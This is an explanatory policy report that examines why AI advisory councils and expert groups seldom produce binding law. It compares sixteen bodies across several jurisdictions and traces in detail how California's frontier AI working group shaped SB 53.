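# Why expert advisory bodies on AI rarely produce binding rules

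## What are expert advisory bodies on AI, and what makes a rule binding?

An expert advisory body on AI is a council, commission, panel or working group that advises a government or an international organisation on artificial intelligence but cannot make law. Its members are usually academics, company staff, lawyers and people from civil society. Its sponsor is the minister, governor, legislature or organisation that sets it up and receives its advice. The sponsor writes the mandate, which sets what the body may examine, what it must deliver, to whom and by when. Since 2018 governments and international organisations have set up dozens of these bodies, and few of their recommendations have become law that binds AI companies.

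Advisory bodies in other fields work under the same limit. The US Congress has created more than 170 temporary commissions since 1989. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) distinguishes commissions that study a policy problem, which can recommend action but not carry it out, from regulatory commissions, which usually hold administrative authority. No advisory body can legislate, so the question is why legislators so seldom turn the advice they receive into law.

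### Five kinds of body

Titles being a poor guide, it is more useful to sort advisory bodies by what the sponsor asks them to deliver.

A standing council advises on issues as they arise, for as long as its sponsor keeps it going. Ireland's government set up its AI Advisory Council in January 2024 for an initial two years. The council answers specific requests from ministers, follows its own workplan and explains AI to the public, according to the Irish Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Membership of the AI Advisory Council*. The council only advises, while Ireland's AI Office will coordinate how the state applies EU rules, as The Irish Times reported in *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026).

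A temporary expert group answers one question, usually in one report, and disbands. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models did this for Governor Gavin Newsom, finishing its California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.)

A scientific assessment panel reports what researchers know and leaves policy choices to others. The UN created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), member states asked the panel for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. The panel, itself advisory, builds partly on recommendations from an earlier temporary group, the Secretary-General's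 High-Level Advisory Body on AI, according to the United Nations.

A law-drafting commission produces legal text. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's running survey of national parliaments, *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), the Brazilian Senate's Temporary Internal Committee on AI reviewed AI bills and developed alternative regulatory frameworks until December 2024, when the Senate approved a comprehensive AI bill. The committee is a borderline case because it belonged to the legislature and so was closer to the vote than an outside panel can be.

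A stakeholder working group gathers people with an interest in the outcome and reports their positions. In a loose example from the same survey, a committee of Argentina's Chamber of Deputies held round tables with entrepreneurs, researchers and public officials between August and October 2024, partly to discuss whether existing law needed restructuring.

These products differ in how much work others must do to turn them into binding rules. A legislature can debate a draft statute as soon as it arrives, but before a scientific finding can bind anyone, a politician has to choose a policy and a lawyer has to draft it.

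### Binding rules and soft law

A binding rule is one that someone is legally obliged to follow, set out in a statute, regulation or treaty in force. Soft law consists of principles, guidelines and codes that set expectations without creating a legal obligation. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant also includes private standards, professional guidelines and certification programmes, and sees the lack of direct enforcement as soft law's main weakness.

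*Soft law 2.0*, a study by a team at Arizona State University, counted 634 soft law programmes on AI published by the end of 2019, over 94% of them from 2015 onwards. Governments had started about a third. Nearly four in five were principles, recommendations or strategies, which an advisory body can write without anyone else's vote. The team saw flexibility as the attraction of soft law, because any organisation can start or amend a programme. But companies need some reason to comply, such as protecting their reputation, getting insurance cover or keeping stricter law away.

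Safety frameworks, documents in which AI companies set out how they will identify and limit severe risks from their models, exist in both binding and voluntary forms. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had promised to publish one by the next summit, in France. The policy database AGORA reproduces the pledge as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the extreme case, the companies commit not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. But the pledge carries no penalty and gives no court or regulator power over a company that breaks it. An earlier promise had already run into this problem. Four leading developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release, but by late April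 2024 three of them had reportedly not yet given access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

On 29 September 2025, sixteen months after Seoul, Newsom made publication a legal duty in California by signing Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its main duties fall on any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to Public.Law's reprint of the statute, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company that fails to publish its framework or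 departs from it risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

The Californian duty is weaker than the Seoul promise in one respect, because legislators did not forbid anyone to build or release a dangerous model. Each company largely decides what its framework commits it to, and the state can then enforce those commitments. According to the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators added a legal consequence because the major developers, which already published frameworks voluntarily, did not all report consistently or sufficiently.

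Countries that endorse the AI recommendations of UNESCO or the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, make a political commitment but not a legal one, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). The Council of Europe's convention on AI, by contrast, is a treaty that will legally bind its parties. As of March 2026, 18 countries and the European Union had signed it, but it was not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Because the definition of a binding rule covers only rules in force, it excludes signed treaties awaiting ratification and bills awaiting a vote.

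Little of what governments have written about the most capable models passes this test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews primary texts from twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, the UK, Japan, Brazil and India. It reports that 22% of the provisions it records on general-purpose AI are in binding law. Outside the EU, it found no binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. The sample excludes the United States and China. The percentage measures how much governments have written in each form, not how strict the rules are, because the study logged roughly one record per section of each document.

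### From advice to obligation

Six steps lie between an expert's advice and a company's legal obligation, and somebody can stop the process at every one of them.

| Step | What happens | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The body agrees on its advice and hands it over | The sponsor, by withholding money or ending the mandate; the members, by failing to agree |
| Government response | The sponsor accepts, rejects or ignores the advice | The sponsor |
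| Bill | A minister or legislator turns the advice into legal text and introduces it | Ministers and legislators who decline to; committees that shelve or rewrite the bill |
| Enactment | The legislature votes and, in many systems, a president or governor signs | Either chamber; whoever holds a veto |
| Entry into force | The start date arrives, or enough states ratify | A legislature that postpones the date; states that do not ratify |
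| Enforcement | A regulator or prosecutor acts on a breach | The official with the power to act; the courts |

An advisory process can end before it produces any advice. In SB 53, California's legislators also provided for a consortium that would design a public computing cluster, report by January 2027 and then dissolve. Those provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

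Governments can usually stop an expert report from having any effect by not responding to it. Critics of US congressional commissions complain that decision-makers mostly ignore their recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the UN General Assembly's terms, the scientific panel presents its annual report to a Global Dialogue of governments and others, and no government has to answer it. When the panel's preliminary report came out in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments not to wait, saying, "What we do with it is now up to all of us" (UN News, 2026). Some fields have a legal trigger, a provision in law that gives expert advice an automatic legal effect or obliges the government to reply. Congress occasionally does something similar by giving a "fast track" to legislation that a commission submits.

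A bill can stall or lose provisions before it passes. Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) reports that, with the bill on hold, the government appeared to be settling on instruments that included a voluntary code of conduct. In California, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire independent auditors from 2030, but legislators removed that clause before passage. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. The lobbying and the removed clause are not enough evidence to establish capture, meaning that industry steered the rule away from the public interest.

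One person or one chamber can block or delay a bill. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, before signing the narrower SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Chile's lower house passed an AI bill in October 2025, but its Senate was still reviewing the text the following May, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union. A higher legislature can also try to intervene, as when members of the US Congress tried and failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws (Skadden, 2025, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*).

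Even a law in force needs someone to enforce it. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalties in SB 53, so a breach would go unpunished if that official did not act. The law's wording also limits what it covers. Most of the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and Pho reports that the law did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI's AI.

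If a recommendation had a 70% chance of surviving each of the six steps, and the chances were independent, only about 12% of recommendations would become enforced law (0.7⁶), even if everyone acted in good faith. In practice the chances are not independent, because whether a government wants a law or only a report affects how hard it pushes at every step. Still, a long list of unadopted recommendations is not enough to determine why governments failed to adopt them.

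### Three degrees of influence

When a law follows a report, the report may have mattered a great deal or hardly at all. At the weakest level of influence, the advice shaped debate, meaning legislators, officials or journalists used its arguments or vocabulary. At the next level, the advice was written into law, meaning the enacted text contains what the body recommended and the record connects the two. The strongest claim is that the advice was decisive, meaning the law would not have passed without it.

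For SB 53, the two weaker claims are easy to support. The legislators named the working group and its report in the act's findings. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, traces the law's basic approach to the working group's report. Under this approach, companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check what they claim. The timing also fits. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, State Senator Scott Wiener amended the bill to include the report's findings about a month after the final report appeared.

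It is much harder to establish whether the report was decisive, because that depends on what California would have done without it. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, months before the final report, and had already tried to pass SB 1047. The leading companies were publishing frameworks anyway, which made a duty to publish easier to accept. But the amendments that followed the report added that duty, and the governor, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53 after his own experts had reported. MultiState's analysts wrote that the report "perhaps gave the green light", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

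The natural way to judge the effect of California's expert panel is to compare the state with a similar place that had none, but neither New York nor Illinois offers a clean comparison. Both enacted frontier AI laws after California did, also built around safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. New York's bill was already under way when California's passed, which suggests that the pressure for such laws did not depend on one report. However, Ziosi credits California's law, SB 53, with inspiring the frameworks in both states.

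Citations do not show that advice influenced a decision either, since a politician who has already decided may quote an expert who agrees. Better evidence would be a decision-maker's account of what they would otherwise have done, or a draft or vote that changed after the advice arrived. The opposite claim, that a government would have legislated sooner if it had not waited for its experts, needs the same kind of evidence.

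## What have AI advisory bodies produced, and did binding law follow?

California's working group delivered its report in June 2025, and by the following January the largest AI developers had new legal duties. Few advisory bodies have had a similar result. Of the sixteen in the table below, seven have not been followed by a general AI law, and only two gave advice that visibly shaped a law now imposing duties on companies.

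The sample consists of the best-known national and international bodies and three from US states where legislators acted. It leaves out dozens of others, including most state task forces. The time given for each body runs from the month when its sponsor announced it or its members first met to the month when its main document came out. Picking the main document takes some judgement. The advisory board of the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) is listed at 36 months, based on the transparency standard the centre published in November 2021, but the centre's review of bias in algorithms came out a year earlier.

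| Body | Sponsor | Dates | Main output | Months to output | What law followed | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU High-Level Expert Group on AI | European Commission | June 2018 to July 2020 | Ethics guidelines, April 2019 | 10 | AI Act, in force August 2024 | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU |
| UK AI Council | UK ministers | May 2019 to June 2023 | AI Roadmap, January 2021 | 20 | None | Nobody |
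| UK CDEI advisory board | UK ministers | November 2018 to September 2023 | The centre's algorithmic transparency standard, November 2021 | 36 | None | Nobody |
| US National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) | Congress, through the Commerce Department | From May 2022 | First annual report, May 2023 | 12 | Executive order of October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Mainly federal agencies, until the revocation |
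| US National Security Commission on AI | Congress | March 2019 to October 2021 | Final report, March 2021 | 24 | Provisions in annual defence acts | The federal government |
| Canada's Advisory Council on AI | Innovation minister | From May 2019 | Report on commercialising AI, February 2020 | 9 | None; the AI bill died in January 2025 | Nobody |
| Ireland's AI Advisory Council | Irish government | From January 2024 | Recommendations on Ireland's AI future, February 2025 | 13 | EU AI Act, in force before the council reported | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI |
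| Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data | Communications minister | From June 2018 | Advice on the Model AI Governance Framework, January 2019 | 7 | None | Nobody |
| China's AI governance expert committee | Ministry of Science and Technology | From March 2019 | Eight governance principles, June 2019 | 3 | Rules on recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media and generative AI (2023) | Companies offering these services in China |
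| Australia's AI Expert Group | Industry minister | February to September 2024 | Advice behind a proposal for mandatory guardrails, September 2024 | 7 | None | Nobody |
| Japan's AI Strategy Council | Prime minister's cabinet | From May 2023 | Report of its study group on legislation, February 2025 | 21 | AI Promotion Act, fully in force September 2025 | The government; companies must cooperate but face no penalty |
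| Brazil's commission of jurists on AI | President of the Senate | March to December 2022 | Draft AI law, December 2022 | 9 | None in force; the Senate approved a bill in December 2024 | Nobody |
| California's frontier AI working group | Governor | September 2024 to June 2025 | Report on frontier AI policy, June 2025 | 9 | SB 53, in force January 2026 | Developers of frontier models |
| Colorado's AI Impact Task Force | State legislature | June 2024 to February 2025 | Report on changing the state's 2024 AI act | 8 | Replacement act of 2026, due to start January 2027 | Companies that build or use AI for important decisions about people |
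| Colorado's AI Policy Work Group | Governor | Autumn 2025 to March 2026 | Proposed replacement for the 2024 act | About 5 | The same replacement act | The same companies |
| UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI | Secretary-General | October 2023 to September 2024 | *Governing AI for Humanity*, September 2024 | 11 | None | Nobody |

### Counting the results

This section assigns each body one of four results: a law that imposes duties on companies, a law that binds only the government, a law without penalties, or no law. A law counts only if it covers AI in general or a broad class of AI systems. That excludes statutes on a single product or use, such as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 or Singapore's 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates.

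The totals depend heavily on what "led to" means. Under a loose reading, any law counts if it came after the sponsor set up the body, no matter who wrote it or why. This includes enacted laws that take effect later and executive orders that a later president revoked. Under a strict reading, a law counts only if it is in force, its text contains what the body recommended, and an official record connects the two.

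| Result | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Law with duties on companies | 6 | 2 |
| Law binding only the government | 2 | 1 |
| Law without penalties | 1 | 1 |
| No law, or none that meets the test | 7 | 12 |

The six in the first row are the EU, Irish, Chinese and Californian bodies and the two in Colorado. Only the EU and Californian bodies pass the strict test. The European Commission derived the minimum requirements for high-risk systems from the expert group's guidelines, according to the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal, and California's legislators named the working group in the text of SB 53. Colorado's work group should also pass in January if the start date holds. Legislators there postponed the 2024 act once before replacing it, which is a good reason not to count the new law before it takes effect.

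The six bodies correspond to fewer than six laws, because Ireland and the EU share one act, as do the two Colorado groups. The three state bodies are in the sample partly because legislators acted in those states. Without them, the loose count falls to three of thirteen and the strict count to one of thirteen. Neither count requires the advice to have been decisive, and even California's record, the clearest of the sixteen, is not enough to show that it was.

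### The United Kingdom: two closed bodies and no AI act

The AI Council was a committee of nineteen people from universities, public bodies and companies such as BT, Mastercard and DeepMind, who sat as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers. It had no basis in statute. According to the UK government's *AI Council* web page, it was meant to support the growth and adoption of AI. It focused on skills, frameworks for sharing data, and public understanding, including "tackling negative perceptions". Only the data-sharing work came close to regulation, and none of the three areas concerned rules for companies that build AI.

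The UK AI Council's main product, the AI Roadmap of January 2021, made sixteen recommendations to help ministers write a national AI strategy. The government published one eight months later. The roadmap succeeded in that sense, but a national strategy does not legally bind companies.

Ministers later credited the council with a "key role" in both that strategy and the March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, according to the UK government's *AI Council* (2023), the notice that announced the council's end. The credit is plausible, but the notice identifies no passage the council changed. The white paper proposed no new AI act and gave existing regulators five principles to apply, at first without any statutory duty to do so. It also announced a review of the council's role. The council met for the last time on 21 June 2023, after its members' terms had run out, and the ministry replaced it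 with a wider pool of expert advisers.

The CDEI's board had a broader remit. Ministers launched the centre in June 2018, and the board was to look for gaps in governance and advise on the need for "specific policy or regulatory action", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*. In The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, a former senior official said people had assumed the centre would get a statutory footing or become an arm's-length body. Instead, ministers brought it wholly inside the new science and technology department in 2023. By then the centre had served under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state.

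The transparency standard gives public bodies a common way to publish information about the algorithms they use in decisions that affect people. A former board member complained that central government had not adopted it widely and that the 2023 white paper did not promote it. Ministers made the standard a requirement for government departments in February 2024, five months after the board closed. The requirement is a matter of policy, so the standard is still not a binding rule in the sense used here.

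The board closed on 9 September 2023 without a government announcement. The government updated the board's web page in a way that sent no alert to subscribers. Members had learned of the decision in August. The department said that the appointments were for a fixed term and that it now preferred to consult a broader group of experts without a formal board. One former member told Computer Weekly that the board could have continued. Neil Lawrence, the interim chair and a member of the AI Council, said nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand. Much of the criticism comes from anonymous former insiders who may be defending their own work, but the unannounced closure and the abandoned plan for independence are facts that do not depend on their opinions.

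Three years later Britain still has no law on frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's framework. The state has no statutory right of access to models, developers have no general duty to report incidents, and nobody has the power to halt a deployment. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily.

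Ministers gave differing signals all autumn. At the Labour Party conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain and said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes the lawyer John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, but that is not a ban on frontier models.

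Four days after that article appeared, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government would consider adding AI measures to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October, and consultation and secondary legislation were to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

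Telecompaper and Smith (2026) read that amendment very differently. Telecompaper presents it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith's opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as giving broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish refusal. If Smith is right, the clause would be the most far-reaching AI power any British government has sought. Even then, the government would have to use that power to make regulations.

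The UK government has put a dedicated AI bill on hold. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that common international principles should come first. He hopes to secure them at the G20 summit in November 2027, and there is no timetable for a domestic bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for comprehensive AI legislation, and the government had responded by stressing the role of existing regulators.

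On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a new law on frontier AI. He feared that Britain would lose access to the most advanced models and opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. In *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Corbett (2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind the November report and, like Reynolds, had ample expert advice, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

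### NAIAC and the executive order

The US Congress provided for the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NAIAC advises the president and the White House office that coordinates federal AI work. Unlike the British councils, it has a statutory basis, and the act lists its topics, which include competitiveness, the workforce, research funding, accountability, and legal rights.

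In a May 2024 summary of its own impact, two years after its first meeting, NAIAC reported 26 public sessions with more than 70 experts, 18 sets of recommendations, six findings and two annual reports. The first annual report contained 14 objectives and 24 proposed actions. The committee also issued a statement that attention to existential risks should not detract from existing risks and opportunities.

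According to the same summary, President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 put many of the committee's recommendations into effect. Its examples include a chief AI officer in each agency, a White House AI council, use of the government's AI risk management framework across federal agencies, easier immigration for AI experts, and a national research resource that gives academics computing power. Nearly all of these are instructions to the government itself. The order also required companies developing the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but that requirement is not on the committee's list.

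Some of the credit belongs to others, since the National Security Commission on AI had already recommended the research resource and a separate federal task force drew up the plan for it in January 2023. When an advisory body makes dozens of recommendations to a government already drafting an order on the same subject, some of them will appear in the final text whether or not the drafters read its reports. The summary gives no example of a provision that changed because of the committee's advice.

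A president can also revoke an executive order at any time. Donald Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. Some of its contents survived in other forms. For instance, a White House memorandum of April 2025 kept the chief AI officers. NAIAC also continued, and early in 2025 it voted on a report for the new administration covering ten topics, from AI in schools to law enforcement. A person familiar with the document described its priorities as competitiveness, the workforce, literacy and education, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations*.

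There has been little sign of activity since. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supports the committee, and its page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* listed no scheduled meetings as of July 2026. The committee's reports had been archived, though NIST still invited nominations for members. The statute that created NAIAC remains, so the committee still legally exists, but Congress could not make any president use it.

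### Canada, Ireland, Singapore and China

Canada had a binding rule on AI before it had an AI council. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, requires federal departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems before using them. The Advisory Council on AI started a month later, with a mandate to build on Canada's strengths in AI, support growth and increase public trust. Its working groups worked on commercialisation and public awareness.

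In June 2022, Canada's innovation ministry proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies to identify and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of global revenue for the worst offences. It left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. Critics objected to this and to the government's failure to consult the public beforehand, although it had had an AI council for three years. A parliamentary committee was still working on the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the session in January 2025, and all unfinished government bills lapsed. The voluntary code for generative AI that the ministry had issued while the bill was pending remained in place. In September 2025 the government appointed a new task force to help with the next national strategy and gave it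 a month to do the work.

Ireland's AI advisory council could not have influenced the main law, the EU's AI Act, because EU negotiators reached political agreement on it in December 2023, a month before the Irish government set up the council. The act was in force by August 2024, half a year before the council published its main recommendations. The government renewed the council's membership in November 2024, according to the Irish government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Advisory Council*. The council's advice could still influence how Ireland applies the act and what it does in areas the act leaves to member states, such as police use of facial recognition, on which the council gave advice in 2024.

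Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, chaired by a former attorney-general, helped the government produce its Model AI Governance Framework in seven months. The framework is voluntary guidance for companies that use AI in decisions about customers. It covers who in the firm should be responsible, how much human involvement a decision needs, and what to explain to the people affected. The government issued a second edition in 2020 and further frameworks for generative AI in 2024 and AI agents in 2026, all voluntary. The government wanted guidance and received it, so the council's advice was not wasted.

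China's committee was the fastest of the sixteen. The Ministry of Science and Technology set it up in March 2019 under the public policy scholar Xue Lan, and by June it had published eight principles, including fairness, respect for privacy, and AI that is safe and controllable. In 2021 it published a longer set of ethical norms for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI, but neither document carries a penalty.

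China did adopt binding rules, and sooner than Europe. Since March 2022, companies have had to let users switch off personalised recommendations. Since January 2023, providers of synthetic media have had to label certain kinds of content, and since August 2023, those offering generative AI to the public have had duties on training data and output. But the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led the drafting of all three sets of rules, and it was not the committee's sponsor. The principles may have given officials a shared vocabulary, which would be the weakest degree of influence, but the regulator's long-standing control of online content is a more obvious source of the rules. China therefore qualifies only under the loose reading.

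### How long advice took, and how long law took

Nine of the sixteen bodies delivered their main document within ten months, and twelve did so within thirteen. The other four were the two British bodies, the US security commission and Japan's council, whose study group on legislation only started work in 2024.

The time from the main document to a law in force varies much more. It was seven months in both Japan and California, and it will be about ten for Colorado's work group if its act starts on time. In China the first of the three sets of rules took effect 33 months after the principles. The EU took 64 months. The Commission spent 24 of them turning guidelines into a proposal, and the Parliament and member states took the other 40 to agree on a text and bring it into force. Most of the act's duties began after that.

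An average of these waits would mislead because it would leave out the bodies whose countries still have no general AI law. In December 2026 there was none in force in Singapore, 95 months after its framework came out, in Canada, 82 months after its council's first report, in the UK, 71 months after the AI Roadmap, or in Brazil, 48 months after its jurists' draft. Some of these countries may get such a law next year and others never will. In several of them, nobody in government was trying to pass one.

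### Patterns that need explaining

Most of the delay comes after the experts have finished. Even the CDEI board's 36 months are fewer than the five years that have passed since its centre published the transparency standard. A faster panel would have saved the EU a few months out of more than six years.

Governments also adopted much of the advice, but rarely by imposing legal duties on companies. Britain's council got the national strategy it sought, NAIAC got an executive order addressed mainly to government agencies, and Singapore's council got a framework that the government is still extending.

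The kind of body seems to matter too. Of the eight standing councils among the sixteen bodies, only Japan's passes the strict test, with a law that has no penalties. Three of the eight temporary groups pass, and Colorado's work group would be a fourth. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence, and a sponsor who already intends to legislate may prefer a temporary group. Where law followed a report within a year, there was already a bill, an act or an official study of legislation.

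Ireland's binding AI rules came from the EU, and China's came from a regulator that had not appointed the expert advisers. British ministers had two advisory bodies for about four years, closed both within three months of each other, and were still arguing against an AI act three years later.

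## Which advice did become law, and what kind of law?

Four of the sixteen bodies came closest to producing binding rules. Legislators wrote advice from California's working group, Japan's AI Strategy Council and the US National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) into statutes. Brazil's commission of jurists drafted a full bill, and one chamber of the Brazilian Congress has passed a version of it. The EU's expert group also shaped a binding law, the AI Act, but the Act came more than five years after the group's guidelines.

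| Body | Mandate | Advice | Bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's working group | September 2024 | Draft, March 2025; final report, 17 June 2025 | SB 53, filed January 2025, rewritten in July | Signed 29 September 2025 |
| Japan's AI Strategy Council | Study group on legislation, from July 2024 | Interim report, 4 February 2025 | 28 February 2025 | Passed 28 May 2025 |
| Brazil's commission of jurists | Early 2022 | Draft statute, December 2022 | Bill 2338, May 2023 | Passed by the Senate, December 2024; not yet law |
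| NSCAI | August 2018 | Several reports from July 2019; final report, 1 March 2021 | Annual defence bills | Provisions in the defence acts for fiscal 2021 and 2022 |

### California: from the veto to SB 53

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have controlled how companies build and release the largest models. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer whose model caused death, injury or damage would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat offence, according to a September 2025 analysis by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

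In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them, and he refused a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, for such an analysis. *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (California Governor's Office, 2025) describes their task in almost the same words as the veto message.

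The group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and released the final version in June (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). The report set out eight principles for the "trust but verify" approach and endorsed no bill.

When Wiener filed SB 53 in January, it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In February he said he was "closely monitoring" the group's work, according to Tech Policy Press's *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. In March he told CalMatters that his office was considering which of the draft's recommendations to add. The 8 July version of the bill, three weeks after the final report, contained the new duties on developers.

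| What the group recommended | What SB 53 contains | What legislators left out or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Public information about safety, security and testing before release | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | The group also wanted disclosure of where training data comes from and how people use the models |
| Mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, for a narrow set of harms at first | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; members of the public may report them too | Most incidents count only if they have already caused harm |
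| Protection for whistleblowers, perhaps including those who report dangers that break no law | Protection for employees who work on critical safety risks and report a specific and substantial danger | Contractors have no protection |
| Risk assessment by independent third parties, and legal protection for outside researchers | Developers describe how they use third parties | No duty to use any, and no protection for researchers |
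| Thresholds that fit the law's purpose and are easy to update | A threshold of 10^26 computing operations, plus a revenue test for the heavier duties; a state department recommends updates every year | Only the legislature can change the definitions |

Legislators followed the group's advice most closely on incident reporting, where they adopted nearly the whole design, and least closely on verification. Bommasani and colleagues called third-party assessment essential because developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their own models. The Assembly's privacy committee added an audit duty in July to carry out the group's advice, according to the committee's analysis, but legislators later dropped it.

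The 5 September amendments that removed the audits also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. Companies would send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from models they use only internally, instead of publishing the assessments. According to the committee's September analysis, all these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. The report had not specified a duty to hire auditors, so Wiener could drop that requirement without contradicting the experts.

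The revenue test is harder to reconcile with the report. The group cautioned against thresholds based on developer size because a small company can build a powerful model, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But it also wrote that a revenue exemption might suit a law meant to protect start-ups, which was the committee's reason for adding one.

Opposing sides can easily use advice this general. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted the passage on developer size when they asked for changes to SB 53. Anthropic, which supported the bill, cited "trust but verify" and praised SB 53 for avoiding the technical mandates of SB 1047.

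In the opening summary of their September analysis, the committee's staff wrote that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". Later in the analysis, they wrote, more accurately, that the bill incorporated "some" of them and also drew on SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act.

### What California would have done without its experts

The legislature was already willing to regulate AI. It had passed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, and the state Senate approved an earlier, narrower version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. The governor had vetoed SB 1047, so the report could be decisive only by changing what he was willing to sign.

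Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, called the expert group's report a "roadmap" for regulating frontier AI and said that SB 53 built on it. But he had chosen the experts and had an obvious interest in showing that his earlier veto had led to something better. The group's leaders made a smaller claim, saying in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the act "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

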